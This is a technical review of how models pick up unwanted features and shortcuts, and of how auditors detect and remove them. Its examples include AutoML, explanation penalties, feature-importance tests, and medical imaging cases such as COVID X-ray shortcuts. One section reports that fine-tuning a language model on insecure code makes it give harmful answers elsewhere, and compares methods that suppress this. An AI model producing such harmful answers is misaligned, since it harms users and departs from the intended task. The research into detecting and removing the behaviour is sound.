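Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits, adding a grey square to a random corner of each. In training, the shade of grey revealed the digit, while in testing it was random. An ordinary network had a test accuracy of 55%, compared with 96% for the same design on images without squares. The penalised network matched that baseline when the squares were marked as irrelevant. The researchers also made a small table by joining columns about iris flowers to columns about breast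 tumours, so that either set of columns predicted the label. Removing the flower columns from the test data cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference to a network penalised for using them.

An AutoML search should not tune $\lambda_1$ by the usual validation score, because a penalty of zero tends to score best when the validation data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger penalty reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

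The developer has to know which inputs to mark. In a table, this may only mean naming a column, though deleting the column gives a stronger guarantee if using it is never acceptable. In images, the area to mark can differ between examples. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes that marking areas by hand can be impractical, although software can do it when the unwanted object is easy to recognise. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) treats people's markings as guidance that may be incomplete, and avoids penalising everything outside the marked objects equally.

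When nobody knows which inputs to mark as ones to avoid, Ross and colleagues suggest training a network, marking the inputs it relied on most, and training another that has to avoid them. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover the baseline accuracy, but some later networks relied on the grey squares again. An expert still has to decide which network uses acceptable features.

The penalty also has no effect on decision trees, because their predictions are constant between splits, so the trees in an AutoML ensemble need another control. For neural networks, it measures sensitivity only at the training examples, so a network's predictions can be flat at those points and still change sharply nearby.

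*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) therefore penalises the largest sensitivity found within a set distance of each example when only the marked inputs vary. This maximum is estimated by random sampling or by computing an upper bound. The table gives the average accuracy across groups and the accuracy in the worst group, for digits with added squares and for skin-lesion photographs, some of which contain a coloured patch.

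| Training method | Digits, average | Digits, worst group | Skin lesions, average | Skin lesions, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 22.4% | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| Original penalty | 92.2% | 85.4% | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| New penalty, random sampling | 93.3% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 78.2% |
| New penalty, upper bound | 97.0% | 94.7% | 85.4% | 71.5% |

On the skin photographs, a search choosing between ordinary training and the penalty would choose ordinary training if it compared average accuracy, and the penalty if it compared accuracy on the worst group. Ghitu and colleagues found that the original penalty had made the network insensitive to the lesions as well as the patches. When they marked fewer of the digit images, the original penalty quickly became less effective, while the upper-bound version worked well until none were marked.

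Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) report less encouraging results in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. They then compared methods that constrain explanations, including penalties of this kind, with methods that alter the training images. Constraining explanations increased the clothing's share of measured importance by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy with the shortcut randomised by at most 1.6 points.

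Training on an extra copy of each image with only the clothing visible raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked best against squares and backgrounds, which the researchers could cut away, and less well against the tint, which also covers the clothing. They tuned the strength of each method on the same randomised images they used to report accuracy, so the gains may be slightly overstated. A developer who penalises a network's explanation therefore can't treat a better-looking explanation as proof that the penalty worked, and needs a separate test in which the unwanted feature changes.

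### Removing a concept inside the network

Sometimes the unwanted feature isn't an input that anyone can mark, but a pattern that a network represents internally. A network's activations are the numbers its layers compute for a given input, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions while a pretrained language model trains on a new task. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives the operation as

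$$h \leftarrow h - Q Q^\top h,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one. For example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and the single unwanted direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the component along that direction is 2. Subtracting it leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, from which later layers can't read the concept along that direction.

To find candidate directions, developers fine-tune the model normally and compare its activations before and after. They summarise the changes with principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation, or with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person or another model then has to recognise the unwanted concept among the candidates.

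Training a language model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and the best-known test concerns this side effect. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for concept ablation and for the paper's own method, GRASP. The middle column counts only coherent answers. A high figure in the last column means the model learned the intended task of writing insecure code.

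| Method | Harmful answers to general questions | Insecure code on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Concept ablation reduced the side effect but also some of the intended learning. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that deleting a concept is too drastic, because the pretrained model may need it for legitimate purposes. GRASP leaves the concept in place and prevents training from increasing the model's reliance on it. It first fine-tunes normally and finds the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix, described by an output vector $u$ and an input vector $v$. It then starts again and removes that direction from every gradient $g$:

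$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u v^\top \rangle\, u v^\top.$$

GRASP requires no label for the concept, but it assumes that the unwanted pattern is the strongest thing the model learns. If the strongest direction belongs to the task, GRASP would suppress part of the task, so the researchers suggest inspecting that direction first. The score of zero comes from 800 answers to only eight questions.

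The same study shows that blocking a direction can become less effective with further training if the direction is incomplete. The researchers blocked learning along a direction derived from labelled harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers was 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after two, which they attribute to the model learning the same behaviour along other directions.

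The shortcut in their third test is closer to one a model might learn by accident. They fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, selecting posts so that 70% leaned right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%. With GRASP, it rose only to 39.7%, and the financial advice was better than after ordinary fine-tuning but worse than before any fine-tuning.

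Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, apply a similar idea to a model that predicts from hospital discharge notes which patients will die within 30 days. They used 49,832 notes, about 1,830 of them for patients who died. A sparse autoencoder produced thousands of internal features, and a language model labelled each one three times. If all three labels described a feature as an artefact of formatting or of removing patients' names, and as unrelated to mortality, the researchers subtracted its contribution during fine-tuning.

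In one configuration, this raised AUC from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the visible artefacts from the notes instead gave 0.855. In the main comparison, AUC was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in five of the eight configurations and lower in the other three. All the notes came from one hospital, so the test notes shared its templates and habits, and we can't tell from the scores whether the model would do better elsewhere. Removing a shortcut that still works in the test data might even lower the score. A language model produced the labels, and clinicians didn't check them. Mu and Chen warn that some features labelled as artefacts may carry medical information.

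## Testing which features a finished model uses

Restricting a model's inputs or changing its training doesn't show which features the finished model depends on, so someone still has to test it. An audit may test whether the model uses a feature or whether the task needs that feature, and the results can differ.

In the earlier income example, verified income $x_1$ has a near copy, stated income $x_2$. Model A predicts with $x_1$ alone. Shuffling $x_1$ raises A's mean squared error by 2, but refitting without $x_1$ raises the error by only about 0.01, because the refitted model can use $x_2$ instead. So A relies on verified income even though a model without it can predict almost as accurately.

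Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, derive both figures for linear models. If feature $j$ has the weight $\beta_j$, the expected increases in mean squared error are approximately

$$\text{shuffling: } 2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j) \qquad\qquad \text{refitting: } \beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(\delta_j),$$

where $\delta_j$ is the part of the feature that the other features can't predict. For verified income, the weight and the variance are both 1, but the variance of $\delta_1$ is only about 0.01.

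The table applies several tests of verified income to Model A and to Model B, which predicts with stated income alone.

| Test of verified income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error after shuffling it | 2 | 0 |
| Increase in error after shuffling it only among people with the same stated income | 0.02 | 0 |
| Average size of its SHAP values | 0.8 | 0 |
| Increase in error after refitting without it | 0.01 | 0.01 |
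| Change in prediction when it rises by 0.1 and stated income stays fixed | 0.1 | 0 |
| Share of its variance that stated income predicts | 99% | 99% |

The refitting figure compares the best models with and without $x_1$, so it is the same whichever model the lender has deployed.

### Shuffling

If shuffling a column changes any prediction, the model uses that column. A rise in error also shows that the model's accuracy depends on the column's normal relationship to the rest of the data, but not that the column contains information about the target. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two identical columns, a target unrelated to either, and a model that predicts $x_1 - x_2$. The model predicts zero on every real row, which is the best possible prediction. Shuffling $x_1$ breaks the match and raises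 the error by 2, as much as for Model A. The same thing happened in the paper's linear model, trained on 7,000 rows. It had learned the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ for two near copies, and shuffling made both look relevant to a target that depended on neither.

Shuffling also creates unrealistic rows. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished school before they were born. The model's predictions for such rows depend on how its algorithm extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch simulated a target that depends on nine features, two of them strongly correlated. With random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above three features with equally large effects, and often above one whose effect was 20% larger. With linear models, the ranking was correct.

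They explain the forests' behaviour with a simpler case, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together but only $x_1$ affects the target. The training data contain no rows with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$. For such a row, some trees base their prediction on the rows with a high $x_1$ and others on the rows with a low $x_2$. The forest therefore technically uses $x_2$, but mainly for combinations of values that it may never be given.

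Borgonovo and colleagues avoid most unrealistic rows by restricting the shuffle. Their software converts each column to a normal distribution, predicts the column from the others, and shuffles only the part it couldn't predict. It then adds the shuffled part back to the prediction and converts the column to its original scale. If the dependence between the columns follows a Gaussian copula, the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones.

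However, restricting the shuffle also changes what the test measures, which would mislead an auditor who wants to know what Model A uses. For Model A, the increase in error falls from 2 to 0.02, because people with the same stated income have almost the same verified income. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) objects that restricted shuffling can greatly understate the importance of correlated features, and notes that it estimates the same quantity as dropping the column and refitting.

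Borgonovo and colleagues also propose moving each value only to the ends of a narrow interval around it and measuring how steeply the prediction changes. The slope is 1 for Model A and 0 for Model B, so the test distinguishes the models without inventing people whose two incomes are far apart. It can miss an abrupt change in the predictions if no real row is near that change.

### SHAP values

SHAP values also mix values from different rows, and they can be zero for a feature that the model uses. Suppose the lender has two columns recording whether someone has missed a payment, one from its own records and one from a credit bureau. They always agree, and half the applicants have missed a payment. A model predicts these risks:

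| | Bureau: no | Bureau: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Lender: no | 10% | 40% |
| Lender: yes | 20% | 30% |

Only the 10% and 30% cells occur in real data, so the average prediction is 20%. For someone with a clean record, revealing the lender's column first raises the average prediction by 5 points, to 25%. Revealing it after the bureau's column lowers the prediction by 5 points, from 15% to 10%. The SHAP value is the average of these two changes, which is zero. It is also zero for people who have missed a payment, even though changing the lender's column alone moves the predicted risk by 10 points.

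Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) give a stronger example in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Their data points form a ring, and the first feature's SHAP values are all zero on the ring even though the predictions there depend on that feature. They suggest shuffling every column separately before computing SHAP values. In the lender's example, the shuffled table contains all four combinations, and the average size of the SHAP values for the lender's column becomes 2.5 points. They prove that if the average size of a feature's SHAP values is small on a table shuffled this way, the feature has little effect on the predictions there. The proof also covers KernelSHAP, the most popular way to approximate SHAP values.

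This remedy creates even more of the unrealistic rows that Hooker and Mentch warn about. These rows help an auditor detect any use of a feature, but they are less useful for estimating how much the feature matters for real applicants.

### Removing a column and refitting

Refitting a model without a column shows whether the other columns can replace it. Hooker and Mentch compared results with and without refitting on hourly bicycle rental data, using a random forest with 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it in the finished forest. When they shuffled it before training a new forest, it looked quite unimportant, presumably because other columns, such as the season, contain much of the same information. Someone deciding which data to collect needs the result from the new forest, but the result from the finished forest is more relevant to how that forest makes its predictions.

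Removing one column at a time can make a whole group of columns look unnecessary. In the income example, removing stated income doesn't change the error and removing verified income raises it by 0.01, but removing both raises it by 1. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing correlated features together as well as separately.

Detecting small differences also takes plenty of validation data, and retraining with another random seed can change them. With AutoML, the auditor has to decide whether to refit only the winning configuration or repeat the whole search. A repeated search may choose a different algorithm, and the comparison then reflects the search more than the deployed model.

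*Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that Shapley values add little to refitting when judging whether a task needs a feature, and that they are much more complicated and take much more computation. Auditors can compare these measures with *xplainfi* (2026), an R package that implements ordinary and restricted shuffling, refitting and several others.

### Changing one input at a time

The most direct test is to change one original column in a real application, rerun the whole pipeline and compare the outputs. A single difference proves that the model uses the column, but finding none is weaker evidence that it doesn't. If a model responds to postcode for 1% of applicants, a test of 300 random applicants has about a 5% chance of missing the effect. The test can also miss it if the auditor tries the wrong values.

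The new value should be plausible for that applicant. If someone's stated income is one standard deviation above average, their verified income is very likely between about 0.8 and 1.2. Over that range, Model A's prediction changes by 0.4 and Model B's doesn't change at all. Hooker and Mentch suggest restricting plots of individual predictions in this way, although finding the plausible range requires estimating how the columns depend on each other. They warn against averaging the restricted curves. For Model B, the average would rise with verified income even though every individual curve is flat, because people with higher verified incomes also have higher stated incomes.

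### Predicting a forbidden attribute

Changing one column at a time doesn't reveal proxies. If a lender has excluded age, an auditor can train a separate model to predict age from the permitted columns. If it predicts age accurately, those columns contain information about age, but the lender's model may not use it.

In the earlier example about credit history, leaving out age raised the weight on credit history from 1 to 1.5, and the extra 0.5 stands in for age. If age had no effect of its own on repayment, credit history would still predict half the variance in age, but its weight would be 1 and no part of that weight would stand in for age. The auditor can tell these cases apart by fitting a comparison model that includes age and checking whether the weight on credit history falls.

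The test for proxies should use all the permitted columns together. Ewald and colleagues' guide describes two independent coin flips and a third variable that records whether they differ. Neither flip alone helps predict the third variable, but the two together determine it. A failed prediction doesn't rule out a proxy, since a better model might succeed.

### Images and text

For models that read images or text, the unwanted feature usually isn't a column, so the auditor has to edit the input. Masking covers part of an image or deletes some words. If the prediction changes, the masked part may have mattered, but the grey patch or broken sentence could also have caused the change.

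Swapping content keeps the input more realistic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the example of a land bird in front of water. If a classifier changes its prediction when someone moves the bird from a forest to a lake, it uses the background. The auditor should also move the bird from one forest to another, to check whether the model is responding to traces of the editing.

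These tests can contradict a persuasive explanation. In the clothing experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues, constraining the model's explanations made them look much better but barely improved its accuracy when the shortcut was random.

Probes, the small classifiers that read a feature from a network's activations, show that the activations contain the feature, but not that the network uses it for its predictions. In the experiment with coloured digits, a probe almost always read the colour correctly. The network still classified most digits correctly when the colours were random, so it depended on colour much less than the probe's accuracy might suggest.

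An auditor can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. In the earlier example of concept ablation, removing one direction turned the activations $(2, 1)$ into $(0.8, -0.6)$. Suppose a probe has found that this direction represents colour.

| How the next layer computes its output | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | 2 | 0.8 |
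| 0.8 × first activation − 0.6 × second activation | 1 | 1 |

The probe detects the same information in both networks, but only the first uses it. To conclude from an unchanged output that a network doesn't use colour, the auditor must have removed a direction that captures all the information about colour and tested enough inputs. Removing a direction can also produce activations that no real input would cause. Replacing the colour component with that of another real image reduces this problem, much as a background swap improves on a grey patch.

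### Explanations of near-tied models

Explanation methods can give conflicting accounts of the same prediction. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, a neural network predicted that a patient had diabetes. According to SHAP, the patient's body mass index counted against diabetes, while according to LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, it counted in favour.

Developers can also manipulate explanations to hide a model's use of a feature. Rawal and colleagues tested whether three measures of explanation quality still favoured the correct explanation in such cases. They used ten models trained on data about credit, reoffending and crime rates. Each model relied on a protected feature, either race or gender, for real rows but behaved differently on artificial ones. The researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming one feature as important.

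Two of the measures, which change the inputs and record how much the output moves, failed to rate the correct explanation above the others in three and seven of the ten cases, respectively. The researchers' own measure, AXE, succeeded in all ten. For each row, AXE finds real rows with similar values of the features that the explanation marks as important, then checks whether the model's predictions for those rows match its prediction for the original row. The correct explanations scored between 0.955 and 1, and the others at most 0.793.

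AXE avoids artificial rows, but it measures which features predict the model's output, which may not be the features the model uses. Suppose Model A approves everyone whose verified income is above average. Stated income alone would recover about 97% of its decisions, so an explanation that wrongly named stated income would score about as well as the correct explanations did in the experiment. So AXE might fail to distinguish Model A from Model B. The experiment also didn't test AXE on the varied near-tied models that an ordinary AutoML search produces.

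### Stacked ensembles

In a stacked ensemble, a column can affect the result through the first-layer models, the second layer, or both. Importance figures for the second layer may show only how much it relies on each first-layer model. The auditor therefore has to change the original column and rerun the whole ensemble.

Averaging the members' importance figures can also mislead. If an ensemble weights Models A and B equally, shuffling verified income raises the ensemble's error by 0.5, while the average of the members' own figures is 1. For importance measured by refitting, *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) adds a statistical reason to combine the models first, since doing so directly reduces the error of the estimate. But refitting a stack is slow. If one run takes two hours, refitting without each of 30 columns in turn takes 60 hours.

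Data preparation can also make a feature's importance harder to measure. Woźnica and colleagues had to compute importance for H2O's stacked ensembles after training. H2O had divided some features into bins, so they gave each original column the rank of its most important bin. This can understate the importance of a column whose effect is spread over many bins. Shuffling the original column before the software divides it avoids the problem.

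### What XAutoML displays

Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2023), in *XAutoML*, present a free tool that lets people inspect the results of an AutoML run in JupyterLab, a programming environment. It lists every candidate with its score. For a chosen candidate, it shows:

- the pipeline as a diagram, and the data after each step
- permutation importance, partial dependence and curves for individual cases
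- a small decision tree that imitates the model, with a measure of how well it does so
- a LIME explanation for any row
- for ensembles, each member's weight and its prediction for any row.

Users can calculate the feature displays at different steps of the pipeline. The lender could see the importance of postcode itself at the start, or of the default rate per postcode after encoding. This helps with automatically generated features, which can otherwise hide how much a model relies on the original column.

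The tool has the same weaknesses as the methods it uses. It shuffles values without restriction, and its imitation tree may split on a correlated column that the model ignores. It can't filter candidates by the importance of a chosen feature, although some users wanted to do this for fairness analysis. It supports only classification of tabular data. People who tried it reported more trust in AutoML, but the study didn't measure how often they caught a model using an unacceptable feature.

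### An audit procedure

For the lender, an audit could go as follows.

1. List the features in question and the reason for each concern. The lender may object to the column, to the information in it, or to the risk that it will stop predicting well. Decide whether the test concerns predicted risks, decisions or both.
2. Run a provenance check to trace every derived feature to its source columns, and reject any that won't be available on the day of application.
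3. Save the complete pipeline, including data preparation and every member of the ensemble, and test it as one function.
4. Change each listed column in several hundred real applications, trying several plausible values. Record the largest change in predicted risk and the number of changed decisions. For images or text, swap the suspect content.
5. Shuffle each column, then shuffle groups of correlated columns together. Check whether the result depends mainly on unrealistic rows. If a column appears to have no effect, also compute SHAP values after shuffling all the columns separately.
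6. Refit without each column, then without each group, using several random seeds. Use these results only to decide whether the task needs the feature.
7. Try to predict each forbidden attribute from all the permitted columns together. If this works, fit a comparison model that includes the attribute, where the lender may use it for testing, and see how the other features' effects change.
8. Test the model on data where the suspected shortcut no longer holds, such as loans from another region or a later year.
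9. Record how many models the search compared and whether anyone chose this one for its explanation, the X-hacking that Sharma and colleagues warn about. Repeat the audit whenever the lender retrains the model, because a new search may return one that uses different features.

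## Case reports and interviews from real projects

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the unwanted feature or knew about it in advance. In the four main cases below, nobody planted a feature, and software searched for the design in only two. Researchers publish such cases because they are surprising, so they show what can happen but not how often. Interviews with AutoML users give some idea of ordinary practice, but none of these studies measures how often deployed AutoML models use features their developers did not intend.

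### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson let an evolutionary search design an electronic circuit on a real chip. The chip was a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire, and a string of 1,800 bits configured 100 of them. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock, which many people thought was impossible. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the signals change.

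Each generation had 50 candidates. The software loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each signal in random order, and scored the candidate by the difference between its average output voltages for the two signals. The best candidate survived unchanged, and the other 49 were altered combinations of high-scoring ones. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

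The scoring method also created a shortcut. The instrument that averaged the voltages responded slightly differently to the two signals, so a useless circuit that just copied its input to its output earned a small positive score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson fixed this by weighting the two readings so that copying scored zero.

To find out which cells the finished circuit used, he held their outputs constant one by one and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells that mattered. Some cells had effects too small for the automatic test to detect individually, but the damage was clear once the software had held all of them constant. Removing correlated columns one at a time can similarly make a whole group look unnecessary.

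Several of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output but still affected the circuit, which the wiring diagram alone would not have shown. Fixing one such cell's result at a constant value severely disrupted the circuit, even though that result wasn't sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

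The circuit also depended on the temperature and the part of the chip used during the search. It worked perfectly over the roughly 10°C range the chip had experienced during the search, but made occasional errors when a light bulb heated the chip to 43°C or an open window cooled it to 23.5°C. The best circuit scored about 7% lower on a different part of the same chip, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. A lender does something similar when it scores each model on data from several regions.

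Thompson's search was fully automated, but it produced a circuit, not a model fitted to past cases. He also wanted the search to exploit the silicon freely, so he had not tried to prevent this result. The result comes from one run on one chip. Still, it shows that a search can use anything that affects the measured score, including physical effects that are not on any list of components.

### Reading a patient's sex from the retina

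For *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021), clinicians on the team uploaded labelled photographs of the back of the eye to Google Cloud AutoML. This commercial service searched over network structures and settings, so the clinicians didn't have to write a model. They chose sex as the target because eye specialists can't readily tell it from these photographs.

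The development data were 173,819 photographs of 84,743 people from UK Biobank, a large health study. The researchers tested the network on later Biobank photographs of other people and on patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The fovea, mentioned in the table, is the small central part of the retina that provides sharp vision.

| Test photographs | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Biobank, good quality | 1,287 | 86.5% |
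| Biobank, too poor for specialists to grade | 714 | 77.0% |
| Moorfields, all | 252 | 78.6% |
| Moorfields, healthy fovea | 144 | 85.4% |
| Moorfields, diseased fovea | 108 | 69.4% |

The developers intended the network to predict sex, and its AUC on the good Biobank photographs was 0.93. But they didn't choose the visual features it used, and they still can't say with confidence what those features are.

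Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea matters because accuracy was lower when it was diseased. Accuracy may instead have been lower because the network had learned mostly from healthy eyes, and diseased eyes look unusual in other ways too. Covering the fovea in photographs of healthy eyes, then covering other areas of the same size, would help distinguish these explanations. The team also mapped the most influential regions, and the maps highlighted the optic nerve and the main blood vessels. However, the service computed these maps from a version of the network optimised for small devices, which may not behave exactly like the version the team tested. The service didn't disclose the structure or settings it had chosen.

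The signal probably isn't limited to the Biobank photographs, because accuracy on healthy eyes was about the same at Moorfields, which used a different camera model. The Moorfields result comes from 144 photographs, so its margin of error is about six percentage points. People can also measure some of the differences once they know what to look for. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval optic disc. A simple statistical model of such measurements had an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults.

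Networks designed by people can detect the same signal. Korot and colleagues cite one that reached an AUC of 0.97 after training on almost 1.8 million photographs. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 in a more varied group of patients. The AutoML service in Korot and colleagues' study couldn't predict age, and its AUC for smoking was only 0.64. The study therefore suggests that people without coding skills can now build models that use hidden signals, but not that automation finds those signals better than experts do.

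If a hospital trains a network to predict heart disease from retinal photographs, leaving sex out of the patient table doesn't remove that information from the photographs. The network may learn to use it if the disease is more common in one sex.

### COVID-19 and the letters on a chest X-ray

In 2020, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks using DenseNet-121, a standard hand-designed structure. They did not search over structures automatically, but, as an AutoML run does, they kept the version from whichever pass through the data had the best validation score.

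The first of their two data sets imitated those in the published studies. It took its COVID-19 cases from a collection of 408 X-rays, mostly copied from scientific papers and websites, and its negative cases from 112,120 X-rays at a single American hospital. Because the positive and negative cases came from separate sources, anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The second data set drew both groups from hospitals in the same region of Spain.

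Networks trained on the first data set did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the other set, even though the Spanish positive and negative cases came from the same region. Two simpler models had the same problem. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a mismatch in what the labels meant doesn't explain it.

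Maps of the image regions that influenced predictions sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters' influence directly by swapping them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it.

| Change to the X-ray | Effect on predicted odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
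|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's letters | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's letters | multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

These figures show that the network used the letters and the position of the shoulders, and the random patches make damage to the image an unlikely explanation. Because the figures come from individual images, they don't measure how much the letters matter on average.

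DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that teams usually share instructions for building a model, not the trained model, and that the same instructions can produce a range of models. The researchers therefore audited hundreds of models built in the same way as the published networks, rather than the networks themselves.

Testing on data from another hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that relies on it will pass the test. They conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

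Other studies of hand-designed networks describe similar problems. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists networks that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it, which is a leaking feature if the model is meant to diagnose patients before treatment. In another case, the scanner's identity predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly. *Mask of Truth* describes experiments that covered different parts of medical images. The resulting scores showed strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of them in glaucoma images, where the study warns that shortcuts can be harder to detect.

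An AutoML service given the same two folders of chest X-rays would face the same problem, because its validation images would also come from those folders. Several network designs failed, which suggests that searching over more of them wouldn't have helped. Nobody in these studies tested that with an AutoML run.

### Beer drinkers' knees

Researchers led by Dartmouth Health trained neural networks to predict things that a knee X-ray should not reveal, such as whether someone avoids beer or refried beans. Medical Economics' *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer* reports that the study used more than 25,000 X-rays. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the networks used ResNet18, another standard hand-designed structure, and had an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

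Small differences between clinics could produce scores like these. Suppose half the patients come from a clinic where 60% drink beer and half from one where 30% do. A network that recognised only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.65. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* lists X-ray equipment and clinic markers among the likely sources of the signal. The networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

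Attempts to remove these signals had little success. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, told Dartmouth Health that a network prevented from learning one of these signals would learn another it had previously ignored. Khani and Liang saw a small effect of this kind in their celebrity networks.

Part of the signal behind the beer predictions could persist at a new hospital, because men and women differ in their knees and may differ in how much beer they drink. In that case the network would be using sex as a proxy, and it would be wrong to conclude that beer changes the knee. An AUC well above 0.5 shows that the images contain information related to the target, but not that the relationship is medical.

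### Who was interviewed

Two studies interviewed AutoML users who worked in fields such as finance, healthcare, retail and research. *Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) interviewed 16 people between October 2019 and March 2020, and *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 19 between May and July 2022. The interviews predate the wide use of agents built on language models, so they offer no evidence about people who hand whole projects to such agents.

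The samples are too small to estimate how common a problem is. If one person in a random sample of 16 reported leaking features, the true share of users who had experienced this could be from about 0.2% to 30%. The samples also weren't random, since Xin and colleagues found nine of their 16 interviewees through personal connections. People can also report only the problems they noticed. The interviews are more useful for learning how people check their models and what those checks would miss.

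### Seeing the search without understanding the model

Xin and colleagues asked their interviewees to rate the tools from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Transparency had the lowest average rating and ease of use the highest.

| Type of tool | Users | Transparency | Interpretability | Customisability | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Commercial platforms | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
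| Open-source packages | 5 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| In-house tools | 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A high transparency rating didn't always mean a user understood the model. A researcher who built logo detectors gave his tool the maximum rating because he could log every run and inspect every network structure. But he had no idea what the structures were doing, and he didn't trust them enough for production. Another interviewee, a product manager working on fraud detection, found it basically impossible to explain to business colleagues how the model decided on a transaction.

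Some of Sun and colleagues' interviewees called AutoML a "double black-box", because the software hides how it found a model that is itself hard to understand. Most platforms gave them some explanation of the resulting model, such as feature importance, but little information about the search. Six of the 19 interviewees made their own charts, often because clients couldn't follow the automatically generated ones. One of the six limited the technical detail in his explanations, partly to avoid confusing clients and partly to stop others copying the idea. Clients who receive such limited explanations may learn little about which features the model uses.

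### Who chooses the features

Nine of the 16 people in the earlier study reported constructing features, and six of them did at least some of it by hand. Some found the automatic tools incomplete or inefficient, while others thought software couldn't replace knowledge of the subject.

They were more willing to let software select the features. Of the six who reported this step, four left it to the AutoML tool, usually as a by-product of training. The other two selected features by hand, one because of the enormous amount of data and the other because the models had to fit onto devices with little memory. Neither reason concerns whether a feature is acceptable. A neuroscience researcher liked that the tool chose features only by the statistical properties of the data, because this removed the bias of the researcher's own habits. However, relying only on those properties is a problem when a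 table contains a leaking column.

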